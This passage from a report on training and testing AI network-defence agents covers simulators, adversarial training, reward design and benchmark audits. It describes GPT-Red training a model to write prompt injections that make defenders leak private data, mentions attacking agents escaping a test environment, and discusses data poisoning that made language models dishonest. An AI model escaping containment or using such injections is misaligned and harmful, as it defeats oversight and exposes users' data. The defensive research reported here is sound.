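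A two-player game can represent this. Each turn, the defender chooses an action a and the attacker chooses an action c, and the next state has probability P(s′ | s, a, c). Each player has its own observations, rewards and policy. In the simplest version, a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender then looks for the policy π_D that achieves

max over π_D of [ min over π_A of E(G) ]

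where π_A is the attacker's policy and E(G) is the defender's expected total reward. This means choosing the policy with the best result against whichever attacker would hurt it most. It gives the defender a guaranteed minimum, on average, but only against moves that the builders included in the game.

The zero-sum version is also a simplification. Restoring a host is a loss for the defender even if no attacker is there to benefit, and an attacker who wants to steal data has different goals from one who wants to destroy it. Builders can give the attacker its own rewards, but this makes the game harder to solve.

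Hicks and colleagues consider a fixed attacker useful early on, because it makes errors in the environment easier to find. They recommend that later versions include attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies or learn from the defender.

### What CAGE 2 leaves out of a real network

A defender that does well in a simulator may do badly on a real network. Hicks and colleagues divide this sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and real networks, including their machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into the observations, actions, turns and rewards that a learning system needs. A hospital could have a perfect copy of its network and still have a large modelling gap, for instance if the system received information that no real monitoring tool provides.

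This advice comes from a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government, so much of it is professional judgement. But some of the problems are easy to see in CAGE 2.

The simulated network always has the same 13 hosts, whereas people add and remove machines on a real one all the time. The original simulator also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024), which introduced a repaired version, lists decoys that don't work as intended, successful attacks that sometimes bring no penalty, and hosts on which the defender often fails to see an intrusion. A defender trained on the original could learn to exploit these faults. Bates and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a faster version from the same project.

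Virtualisation also includes green agents, whose false alarms can change the right decision. Suppose 5% of hosts are compromised in the restore-or-wait example. An alert then means a 42% chance of compromise, and the defender should restore the host. If night-shift logins and software updates raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the chance falls to 16% and the defender should wait. In a simulator without users, false alarms might never happen, and shutting down a busy machine would seem harmless. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing green agents on real logs where possible.

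One gap between simulated and real networks is in what the defender sees. Some simulators tell it directly whether a host is compromised, which the workshop's participants called a "magic" observation. A few bits per host can also be too little information, since a human analyst could read the logs. Hicks and colleagues prefer CyberWheel's approach of building observations from existing detection tools.

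CAGE 2 also simplifies time. Restoring a host takes one turn, the same as any other action. On a real network it might take much longer than a scan, and the attacker can keep moving in the meantime. Real attackers and defenders also don't take turns. Bates and colleagues show that an attacker can seize a host and lose it again within one turn without this appearing in the observation or the score. They therefore count the largest number of hosts compromised at any point in the turn.

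The order of moves can greatly affect the results. McFadden and colleagues trained one MiniCAGE defender to move before the attacker. It scored -17.2 in that order, but -72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of a defender trained to move second fell only from -15.8 to -21.0 when the order changed. Builders who keep turns for convenience should at least test the defender with the order reversed.

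### Common mistakes in published models

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers, published from 2018 to 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. "Deep" means that the program uses a neural network to choose its actions or to estimate how good they are. The review identifies 11 common pitfalls, three of which concern the model phase:

| Modelling pitfall | Papers with a clear problem | Papers with a partial problem | Papers without the problem |
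|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description of the decision process | 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Decision process that doesn't fit the security task | 17 | 6 | 43 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 | 26 |

Incomplete descriptions most often leave out details of the state, which makes the system hard for others to check or rebuild. A paper might say only that its system is rewarded for detecting attacks and penalized for false alarms. But the sizes of those rewards and penalties can reverse a decision, as the restore-or-wait example shows.

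A decision process can also be the wrong model for a task. When a malware detector labels a file, the label usually does not affect which file arrives next. Reinforcement learning assumes that actions affect what follows, so it may learn meaningless patterns from the order of the training files.

The 40 papers with the third problem treat the defender, or whatever else the AI controls, as if it could see everything that matters. Eight of them acknowledge the missing information but do nothing about it. A defender built this way can have blind spots that an attacker may find.

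To see how much such choices matter, McFadden and colleagues changed the model behind Link, a program that learns to find a common type of website flaw. The original model used the same description for several different attempts, so the program couldn't tell them apart. Separating them lengthened the description from 47 numbers to 53, and the average share of flaws found over 20 runs rose from 75% to 85%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (59% to 91% and 77% to 94%), so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

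Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review excludes systems in which several agents learn together. Its percentages therefore describe security research in general better than they describe CAGE-style defenders. The review also shares several authors with the workshop paper and the study by Bates and colleagues, so the agreement between the three is less convincing than it would be from separate groups.

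### Which kind of AI fits

How the problem is described narrows the choice of AI. A classifier, which assigns a label such as "malicious" or "harmless", suits problems where each file or alert is judged separately. Reinforcement learning suits problems that involve a series of actions, where each action changes what happens next.

| Type | Data needs | Speed in use | Explainability | Transfer to new networks |
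|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Examples, usually labelled | Very fast | Good for simple models, poor for large neural networks | Often needs new examples |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator and often millions of steps | Very fast | Poor | Poor, especially if the number of hosts changes |
| Graph-based policy | A simulator, preferably with varied networks | Fast | Poor | Better when the layout changes |
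| Language-model agent | Little task-specific training, but good logs, tools and instructions | Slow | Gives readable reasons, which may be wrong | Promising, but needs testing |
| Hybrid | Depends on the parts | Fast if it runs without the language model | Depends on the part that acts | Depends on the part that acts |

In CAGE 2, a standard neural network takes 52 bits as input and chooses among 145 actions. Adding one host would change these to 56 bits and 156 actions, so the old neural network would no longer fit. A graph-based policy treats each host as a point and each connection as a line. It applies the same calculation to every host, using information from the hosts connected to it, and then scores the possible actions. An extra host adds another point to the graph, so the policy still fits. Hicks and colleagues recommend this design, or a related one based on attention, for networks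 that change. Neither design helps if the new network has unfamiliar software or a different kind of attacker.

Language-model agents' general training already covers a good deal about computers, so they may not need to train in a simulator. They can also write specific instructions for real equipment. In Frydman and colleagues' system, one agent suggests a protection, another turns it into commands for a firewall, switch or router, and a third checks the commands. The system then replays the attack on an emulated network that runs the manufacturers' own software.

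Across three networks and four kinds of attack, 46.7% of the protections hindered the attack and kept basic connections working. For a single agent with the same language model and tools, the figure was 10.7%. More than half of the protections still failed, even though any reduction in the attack's progress counted as hindering it. A defender would want to run these tests before changing a live network. The agents' explanations need checking too, because language models sometimes invent threats or miss real ones.

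Speed and trust are the main reasons to combine methods. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is too slow and too risky to control a defender directly, so they use one only during training and then discard it. They periodically give it examples of an attack spreading, and it recommends an action for each host. The learning program gets a small bonus when its choice matches this advice, but it never has to follow the advice.

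In CAGE 2, the hybrid's main advantage was faster learning. After 100,000 steps against B-line, it scored -61.3, compared with -89.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning. After 300,000 steps, the scores were much closer, at -17.9 and -21.5. The finished defender is as fast as any other reinforcement-learning policy but no easier to explain. The researchers tested it only against the two scripted attackers.

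A classifier is probably enough to rank the small hospital's alerts, since ranking them changes nothing on the network. If the hospital later wants the tool to disconnect computers on its own, the vendor will need a model of the consequences, including how an intruder might respond and which patients depend on each machine.

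## The training phase: teaching the system to meet attackers that adapt

A defending system learns to stop the attacks included in its training, so an attacker who can change methods will look for an attack that wasn't included. Builders try to prepare the system for this by including an attacker in training. The attacker can be a script or another AI, and training methods differ mostly in how freely the attacker can respond to the defender.

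### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the detector that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples. Adversarial training first lets an attacker alter each example to cause as much error as possible, and then looks for the detector that does best on the altered examples. Ebrahimi et al., in *A Framework for Developing Adversarially Robust Cyber Defense AI Agents*, write this as a min-max problem:

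min over φ of E [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h_φ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is an input, such as a malware file, and y is its correct label.
- h_φ is the detector, and φ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For a file, x + δ means the edited file, not a literal sum.
- ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's answer is.
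- E is the average over all the examples.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each file that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the builders look for the φ that minimizes the average of these worst-case losses.

The builders also choose Δ, the set of changes that the simulated attacker can make to a malware file. If they leave out a change that real attackers use, the detector isn't trained against it. Including changes that would break the malware means training the detector on files that nobody would send.

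Ebrahimi et al. alternate between the two halves of the problem:

1. Take malicious files that the detector already catches.
2. Have an attacking program edit each one to get it past the detector.
3. Run the detector on the edited files and add up its losses.
4. Adjust φ slightly to reduce the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss barely changes.
6. Train the attacking program against the improved detector and start again.

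Finding the most effective change to a file is usually impractical, so step 2 uses a reasonably effective one. The finished detector resists the attacks that this program can find, but it isn't guaranteed to resist others. The loop also uses only malicious files, so a detector could lower its loss by calling everything malware. Builders therefore need to measure false alarms on legitimate files, as Ebrahimi et al. do.

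Adversarial training can make a model worse at its ordinary job. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, trained three image classifiers with and without it and measured their accuracy:

| Classifier | Ordinary training, normal images | Ordinary training, attacked images | Adversarial training, normal images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 2% | 83% | 52% |
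| ResNet-50 | 94% | 1% | 84% | 51% |
| VGG11 | 92% | 3% | 77% | 44% |

The classifiers lost 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on normal images and still misclassified about half of the attacked ones. The loss may differ for malware or network traffic, but a security team should ask how much accuracy a system loses on normal inputs and how often it misclassifies attacked ones.

### Three detectors and an attacker who chooses

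Suppose a company can choose among three detectors, and attackers have two methods, A and B. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector catches.

| Detector | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Third | 85% | 80% | 80% |

If attackers only use A, the first detector is best. But an attacker who knows the first detector is running will switch to B and get through 60% of the time. When the attacker can choose, the third detector is the best of the three, even though it doesn't score highest against either attack.

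The company could also pick between the first two detectors at random, so that the attacker doesn't know which one is running. If it uses the first with probability p, it catches 95p + 50(1 − p) percent of A attacks and 40p + 90(1 − p) percent of B attacks. The attacker will use whichever number is lower, so the company should make them equal. This happens when p is about 42%, and the company then catches about 69% of attacks whatever the attacker does. That is better than either detector alone, but worse than the 80% from the third. (Using the third detector eight times in nine and the second once would raise the guarantee slightly, to 81%.)

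Randomising works here because each of the first two detectors is good at catching what the other misses. Ahmed and colleagues tested a defence that answered each query with a model picked at random from a set, and the attacker generally still won. Adversarial training only delayed this slightly. An altered image that fools one model often fools the others, and the researchers traced this to the models' gradients, which show how to change an image to increase a model's error. The gradients were similar enough that one change could increase the error of several models. The attacker could see these gradients in full, which an outsider usually can't, so this was a hard test of randomising.

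### Training against emulated attacks

Ebrahimi et al. call their framework RADAR, for "RL-based adversarial attack robustness". It has two phases, one for learning to attack and one for using those attacks to improve the detector.

The attacker in the first phase is a reinforcement learner. Its state is a malware file, and its actions are ten kinds of edit that leave the malware working, such as compressing the file or changing its timestamp. It earns a fixed reward when an edited file still works and gets past the detector.

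Ebrahimi et al. tested this attacker on three malware detectors. Its edited files evaded them 28%, 23% and 19% of the time, compared with 21%, 18% and 14% for the best existing methods. A stronger attacker gives the detector harder examples to train on, and its successful edits show the builders where the detector is weak. Compression, for example, appeared in more than a third of the successful sequences of edits against two of the detectors, but in only 16% against the third.

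The second phase trains the detector on the edited files, using the loop above. Ebrahimi et al. report that this training cut the attack success rate about sevenfold on average, although one passage of their paper gives the figure as "up to seven times". A sevenfold cut would, for example, reduce an evasion rate of 28% to 4%.

That is a large improvement against an attacker limited to ten edits. An attacker with the malware's source code can rewrite the program itself, which none of the ten edits allows. Ebrahimi et al. suggest adding more edits, possibly by having an AI extract them from the behaviour of real attackers.

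### Training against several scripted attackers

For a defender that takes actions on a network, the simplest way to vary the attackers in training is to write several attack scripts. The CAGE 2 defender that trained against only one script, B-line, did badly against another, Meander.

Training against varied attackers may even help a defender against a familiar one. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained against both scripts scored slightly higher against Meander than one trained only against Meander. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the red agent switches at random between trying to reach the usual CAGE targets and trying to reach the database, front-end and authentication servers, so the blue agent can't rely on guarding a single route.

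The proportion of each attack in the practice set also matters. Suppose the company in the example chooses the detector with the best average result on that set. It will pick the first detector if more than 80% of the attacks are A, the second if fewer than about 22% are, and the third otherwise. If 90% of past attacks were A and the company copies that mix, it will pick the first detector, which is the one B beats most easily.

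Scripts also can't produce new strategies. A defender may learn the patterns of every script and still fail against an attacker with a different plan, as the leading CAGE 4 defenders did when Masukawa and colleagues trained a language model to attack them.

### Training red and blue agents together

In joint training, the red agent learns as well. Hicks and colleagues hope this will reveal new attack strategies in a simulator, so defenders can prepare before anyone uses them on a real network. CAGE 4 originally let only the blue team learn, so *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extended it to train both sides in competition.

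There are several ways to pair attackers and defenders in training. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares three of them for wind-farm controllers that must handle false sensor readings. In the "arms race", each new defender trains against only the newest attacker. In the second method, each new defender trains against attackers picked at random from all earlier ones. In the third, self-play, one attacker and one defender learn at the same time.

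The three detectors show how an arms race can go wrong. The first detector works best against A, so the defender chooses it. The attacker switches to B, the defender switches to the second detector, which works best against B, and the attacker goes back to A. This can continue forever without reaching the third detector, because it is never the best choice against the latest attack. If the defender trains against a pool that contains A and B equally, the third detector is immediately the best choice. The defender needs more training time with a pool, some of it against old attackers that are no longer much of a challenge.

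Self-play has a different weakness, which is that each side can specialize in beating the other and its skill may not carry over to other opponents. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how AlphaStar, an AI that plays a strategy game, dealt with this. Its main agents played against "exploiters" trained to find their weaknesses, and against past versions of the agents so that they did not forget what they had learned.

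OpenAI has used the same general idea on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a language model that learns to write prompt injections while a varied group of other models learns to resist them. In each round:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web search result.
2. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender send out private data. It tries out attacks on the defender and revises them.
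3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Both models learn from the result.

Using varied defenders keeps the attacker from learning the quirks of just one. The checks in step 3 also matter because without them the attacker could win by changing something that no real outsider controls. Similarly, a red agent in a network simulator could win by exploiting a bug in the simulator.

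GPT-Red found working attacks on all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models, and it found more than human testers did on a set of test scenarios. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company described as its most resistant model at the time. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". The method is still relevant to a defending system that uses a language model to read logs.

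### How the reward changes a defender's behaviour

A poorly chosen reward can spoil training regardless of the opponent. Most cyber simulators use a dense reward, which scores the defender on nearly every turn by adding up penalties for compromised hosts and for certain actions. A sparse reward scores the defender only in a few situations.

Bates and colleagues compared the two in MiniCAGE and in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator where they used networks of 2 to 50 hosts. They trained 25 defenders for each set-up, then tested each in 1,000 simulated attacks. Lower numbers in the table are better.

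| Reward | Yawning Titan: average hosts compromised | MiniCAGE: average hosts compromised | MiniCAGE: average in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: bonus while the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: penalty when the attacker reaches its goal | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse: both | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: penalty for each compromised host | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
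| Dense: the standard or a similar mix of penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The two sparse rewards that included a bonus clearly did best in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first in the 50-host network, all 25 defenders trained with either of these rewards found the best possible strategy, while none of the defenders trained with dense rewards did.

Penalizing the defender only for the worst outcome worked badly. As the defender improves, the attacker reaches its goal less often, so the penalty becomes rare and the defender has little to learn from.

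The MiniCAGE results are less clear. The average improved only from 1.41 to 1.29 hosts, and the worst cases were worse than with the standard reward. The bonus did change the defender's behaviour. The attacker gained high-level access in the enterprise subnet 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the standard reward, and the defender mostly confined it to users' computers. The defender also restored hosts less often, although its reward didn't discourage this. But the attacker disrupted the critical server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. A hospital that most needs to protect one server might prefer the standard reward.

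Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal as the default. They caution that these may work well partly because each simulated attack starts with the network secure or nearly so, which lets the defender earn the bonus early. Their attackers also followed fixed strategies. When the order of moves was random, every reward gave much worse results, so improving the reward doesn't remove the need to train against more varied opponents.

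### Using a language model to guide training

Sparse rewards can leave a learner searching for a long time before it stumbles on a good action. Advice from a language model can shorten the search. Martinez and colleagues add their small bonus for following the advice directly to the reward:

new reward = r + β × w(a)

Here r is the simulator's reward, a is the defender's action, and β is 0.01. The weight w(a) is 1 if the action matches the language model's advice for that host, lower for related actions, and zero for all others. Bad advice can therefore add at most 0.01 to a reward.

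The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave advice after the first 20 batches of 2,048 steps and every ten batches after that, or about 13 times in a run of 300,000 steps. Each time, it was given up to 20 recent moments when the attacker had just spread to a new host, with no more than three involving the same host.

The guidance sped up learning against Meander as well as B-line. Against Meander in CAGE 2, the guided defender scored -98.8 after 100,000 steps, compared with -139.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning. By 300,000 steps, the scores were nearly equal, at -28.6 and -30.4. The gap stayed wide in only one of the four comparisons, against Meander in the older CAGE 1, where the final scores were -9.7 and -27.7.

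The language model may not account for all of the gain. When it gave no advice about a newly compromised host, the method gave the full bonus for restoring that host, and this simple rule may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each attacker's usual route, which nobody could do for an attacker whose plan is unknown.

A language model can also write the rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the model receives a description of how the attacker and defender should behave, such as an aggressive attacker and a proactive defender, and suggests rewards for them. This saves work, but a defender could learn the wrong behavior from these rewards just as much as from rewards chosen by a person.

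### Improving a defence without retraining

A language-model agent can strengthen a system without any change to its own parameters. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, do this with a contest between a red team and a blue team, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe the steps:

1. The red agent probes an application and reports any flaw it can exploit, with the file, the cause and a way to reproduce the attack.
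2. The blue agent finds the flaw in the source code and writes a patch.
3. The system restarts the application and checks that it still works and that the attack now fails. If the patch fails, the blue agent can try up to three more times.
4. The red agent attacks the patched application, and the next round begins.

The agents start each round with no memory of the last. Progress carries over only through the patched application, where the easy attacks no longer work and the red agent has to find others.

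Huang and colleagues tested the loop on ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program. After five rounds, the blue agent had fixed 90% of them. None of its patches broke the program, but a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead of competing broke the service in up to 60% of cases. A service that is down can't be attacked, so those patches would have counted as successes if the test had measured only blocked attacks. The loop also used over 18% fewer tokens, the units of text that language-model companies charge for.

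The test covered only ten vulnerabilities in one program, so nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to over 99%. The success rate was 45% on a different task, in which the blue agent wrote rules to block jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues report the same 90% figure, but the two papers share several authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also used the same language model for both agents, so the red agent may overlook the same flaws as the blue one.

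COHORT, the system that replays an attack after each proposed protection, improves a network in a similar way. Its checking agent, the critic, can send commands back for correction up to five times. Across 1,782 attempts with three versions of the system, Frydman and colleagues found that about three-quarters of COHORT's gain over a single agent came from splitting the work among specialised agents, and the rest came from acting on the critic's comments. The critic also made the protections more aggressive, and the share that left basic connections working fell from 94.3% to 88.0%.

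Frydman and colleagues then added the successful protections to a single network, one at a time. They kept a protection only if the attack did no better than before and the connections still worked. The reduction in successful attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth protection. Unlike COHORT's attacker, the red agent in RvB can look for another way in, so it better models an attacker who adapts.

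### Looking after the training data

Builders need to know where their training data came from. For each batch, they can record who collected it, when and on what network, and how it was labeled. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that records of complex real attacks are scarce, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. Experts take a long time to label malware and software flaws, and many labels for flaws are wrong, so a detector trained on them learns the errors too.

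Developers should also set some attacks aside for testing before training starts, and put each family of attacks entirely in either the training set or the test set. A program like RADAR's attacker can turn one malware file into many variants. If some variants are used for training and others for testing, a detector can do well just by recognising the original file. Joint training has a similar problem, because a defender will look strong against the attacking agent it practised with. The testing phase covers how the defender performs against unseen attackers.

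Poisoning is hard to spot because a small amount of bad data can be enough to change a model's behavior. Liu and colleagues found that language models could become dishonest on unrelated topics when only 1% to 5% of their additional training data was flawed. Reducing the share of flawed data made the models only slightly more honest. The experiment tested honesty in language models, so it doesn't show how much bad data would spoil an intrusion detector. But it is a reason not to assume that many good examples will cancel out a few bad ones.

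Builders can compare each new batch of training data with older data they trust, and look into sudden changes in the labels or in the share coming from one source. They can also train the detector with and without a doubtful source and compare the two versions on a trusted test set that nobody outside the team can alter. If the hospital's vendor retrains its tool on the hospital's alerts, someone should first check that a sample of the alerts labeled "harmless" were in fact harmless.

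### Should defenders train agents that can attack?

Several of these methods need an AI that is good at attacking. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders have to build such agents, including ones that can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software.

Their argument is mainly economic. A sophisticated attack used to take skilled people so long that it was worthwhile only against valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of targets cheaply, so it doesn't need to succeed often. An attacker who spent $2 per attempt and succeeded once in 500 would pay $1,000 for each break-in. Safety training and filters won't stop this, they argue, because attackers can download a model and retrain it to remove them. Defenders therefore need to train an attacker of their own to learn how such attacks will unfold. Reinforcement learning suits this training because an attempt to exploit a flaw either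 works or fails.

The obvious objection is misuse. Someone could steal or leak the agent, or it could attack something outside its test network. Zhuo and colleagues accept that limiting such an agent to responsible researchers may be even harder than building it. They propose three safeguards:

- Developers would measure the abilities of each version and decide from the results where it may run and who may use it.
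- The attacking agent would stay in an isolated cyber range that records everything it does.
- Only defensive products would leave the range, such as patches, tests and agents trained to detect and repair flaws.

They add that other people will develop attacking agents whatever defenders do, so holding back would only leave defenders less prepared. They also argue that even unreliable tools spread quickly once they make attacks cheaper, in response to critics who expect criminals to make little use of AI because it is unreliable.

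Events since the paper appeared in February 2026 support both sides. The Hugging Face break-in made the need to prepare more urgent. But the agents responsible had escaped from a test environment, and the second safeguard depends on keeping such agents inside one. The third safeguard is also imperfect, because an agent that finds the cause of a flaw in order to repair it has already done part of an attacker's work.

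Much of the training described in this section needs far less dangerous attackers. A red agent in CAGE 2 chooses from a simulator's list of moves, and Bates and colleagues judge that their work in such simulators gives real attackers no meaningful help. RADAR's attacker is riskier because it edits working malware. Ebrahimi et al. suggest restricting access to the attacker's code, or offering it as a service and monitoring who uses it. A builder can start with the least capable attacker that still beats the current defender, and leave agents that exploit real software to organisations that can contain them.

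## The testing phase: finding out whether the defence works

A defending system can score well in training because it has learned to defend networks in general, or because it has memorised one network and one attacker. Testers have to find out which. They can run six tests, roughly in order of cost, so that a weak system fails before anyone spends weeks on it:

1. Simple baseline: compare the system with doing nothing, acting at random and following a simple rule. It fails if it doesn't clearly beat all three.
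2. Unseen attacks: use attackers whose goals, methods or speed differ from those in training. Failure is a sharp drop from the score against familiar attackers.
3. Unseen networks: reorder, add and remove machines, then switch to a different network. Failure is a sharp drop although the attacker is the same, or a system that can't run at all without retraining.
4. Adaptive attacker: let the attacker see what happened and try again. Failure is an attacker that keeps finding new ways in.
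5. Harm to normal service: run the system among ordinary users, with and without an attack. Failure is more false alarms than the staff can read, or a defence that costs more than the attack.
6. Cyber range: use real operating systems and monitoring tools. Failure may be commands that never take effect, alerts that never arrive, or good simulator results that disappear.

Organisations differ on how large a drop counts as failure, so testers should write down their pass marks before they see any results.

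### Baselines and common mistakes

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) learned by accident how useful it is to include a baseline defender that does nothing. In some of their early tests, a fault stopped the automated attacker from working properly, and they assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when the do-nothing defender performed very well. After that, they began each day by running the attacker with no defender to check that it still worked.

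Random actions are another useful baseline. McFadden and colleagues trained a program to disguise malware from a detector and compared it with one that picked its edits at random. The random version also performed well, so much of the trained program's success came from the edits available to it rather than from anything it had learned. A defensive system with powerful actions could look skilful for the same reason. For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same information and actions as the system being tested.

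Chance can also mislead testers. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on it, so two defenders trained in the same way can behave quite differently. McFadden and colleagues recommend training and testing at least five defenders, and 20 or even 50 to support stronger claims. A vendor that trained ten defenders and reported only the best one would lead buyers to expect too much of the next one.

Every one of the 66 papers in their review had at least two of the 11 pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. These are the ones that matter most for testing:

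| Testing pitfall | Papers with a clear problem | Papers with a partial problem | Papers without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check on how results vary between training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| No evidence that the system had stopped changing when training ended | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Attackers, networks or software stay fixed when real ones would change | 23 | 13 | 30 |
| Gains may come from the set-up and not from learning | 15 | 18 | 33 |
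| Environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 39 |
| Needs something that real users couldn't provide | 10 | 9 | 47 |

An easy test can make a system look much more effective than it is. In one experiment, a program that looks for database flaws in websites trained on sites that don't filter what visitors type. It then found 88.7% of the flaws on similar sites but only 29.8% on sites that do filter. Training on both kinds of site raised the second figure only to 41.1%.

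### What a CAGE 4 score measures

Researchers often use CAGE 4 scores to decide which network defender is better. In their November audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran KEEP, a graph-based defender, and H-MARL Expert, which splits the job among specialised policies. Most new work uses these two for comparison. KEEP averaged -191.34 and H-MARL Expert averaged -131.34, close to their published scores of -193.68 and -129.53. A defender that did nothing scored about -6,593, so both clearly helped.

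The published numbers were therefore accurate, but they depend more than readers assume on how often a defender orders machines restored. CAGE 4 deducts points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. It also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the contest's instructions. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of the points KEEP loses and 27.3% of those H-MARL loses. When Rice and colleagues ran both defenders on the same 100 simulated attacks, H-MARL led by 50.89 points, 40.3 of which came from ordering fewer restores.

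CAGE 4 also penalises teams for restores that never happen. A restore takes five turns, and if an agent gets another order in that time, the simulator drops the new order without an error message. If the dropped order was a restore, the team still loses a point. The standard observations don't show whether an agent is busy.

Both reference defenders avoid this because their developers added checking code. Rice and colleagues turned the checks off to measure their effect. KEEP lost another 99.58 points and H-MARL another 145.98, which more than doubled H-MARL's loss. Yet H-MARL carried out the same actions as before in all 100 runs, so its score fell without any change on the network.

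Chance also affects the scores. The contest's test script fixes the random events in the environment but not the defender's own random choices, which caused 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's runs. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, nobody can tell from the leaderboard which is better.

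Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in KEEP's training code and then trained it from scratch three times. The results averaged -316.72, -218.71 and -189.97, and only the last matched the released version.

The audit also examined five published comparisons: the contest's leaderboard, Trident (the study in which a language model learned to beat CAGE 4 defenders), a red-team evaluation by Shaikh and colleagues, and papers on two newer defenders, ACDZero and HC-MARL. None gives enough detail about the version tested, the random variation, the scoring and the attacker for readers to compare its numbers reliably with others.

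| Comparison | Main problems |
|---|---|
| CAGE 4 leaderboard | One average per entry, with no measure of chance variation; the top four teams released no code |
| Trident | Used a retrained KEEP but didn't identify the exact version |
| ACDZero | Didn't define a "correct" recovery or count restores |
| HC-MARL | Used seven defending agents where the contest has five; compared itself with a weaker version of H-MARL |
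| Shaikh and colleagues | Didn't identify the version of H-MARL or report chance variation |

HC-MARL's comparison is affected most. Its two versions scored -131.6 and -146.2, both worse than H-MARL Expert's published score of -129.53. They look better in the paper because it lists H-MARL at -181.62, which is the score of a different H-MARL version.

ACDZero's paper reports that 71% of its recoveries were correct, compared with 61% of KEEP's. Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct if "correct" meant that an attacker was really on the machine, and 71.6% if it meant only that an alert had named the machine. ACDZero's ten-point lead therefore means little without a definition of "correct".

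Trident's main result holds up better, because its retrained version of KEEP scored about nine points below the released version, a gap far too small to explain a 628% average worsening under attack.

The audit covers one simulator and two defenders, so other benchmarks may not have these faults. Rice and colleagues ask researchers to state which version they tested, how they sampled the runs, what they scored and which attacker they used. They also ask for separate counts of actions ordered and actions completed, which would have exposed the dropped restores years earlier.

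### Unseen attackers

A new attacker can cause trouble even if it is no cleverer than the old ones. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the study behind KEEP, tested this in CAGE 2 with slower versions of B-line and Meander that had a 50% chance of doing nothing at each turn.

One defender tested came from Cardiff, a top performer in the original contest. It had one expert policy for each scripted attacker and a rule for choosing between them. On the standard test, its total score of -54.57 was slightly better than the -57.30 of the study's best graph-based defender. Against the slow attackers, the Cardiff defender's losses grew by as much as 1,982%, to about 21 times their original size. It mistook the slow Meander for B-line and used the wrong expert. The graph-based defender did about 50% better against the slow B-line than against the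 normal one, as expected, because the slow version wastes half its turns.

The researchers designed both the test and the winning defender, so a neutral test might show a smaller difference. Still, the top performer on the familiar test failed badly after a very small change.

Training against both scripts helps, but the resulting defender may do worse against one script than a defender trained only on that script. McFadden and colleagues found that a defender trained on a mixture scored -40.2 against B-line, compared with -79.0 for one trained only on Meander and -19.0 for one trained only on B-line. Testers should look at the result for each attacker separately, because a single average would hide these differences.

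Rice and colleagues tested the CAGE 4 defenders against a more damaging attacker, Wrecker. It has the same available moves as the standard attacker, but it takes over machines faster, returns to the ones it controls and spends more of its time disrupting services. KEEP's score fell from -187.32 to -1,115.65 and H-MARL's from -136.43 to -842.76, about six times the loss in each case.

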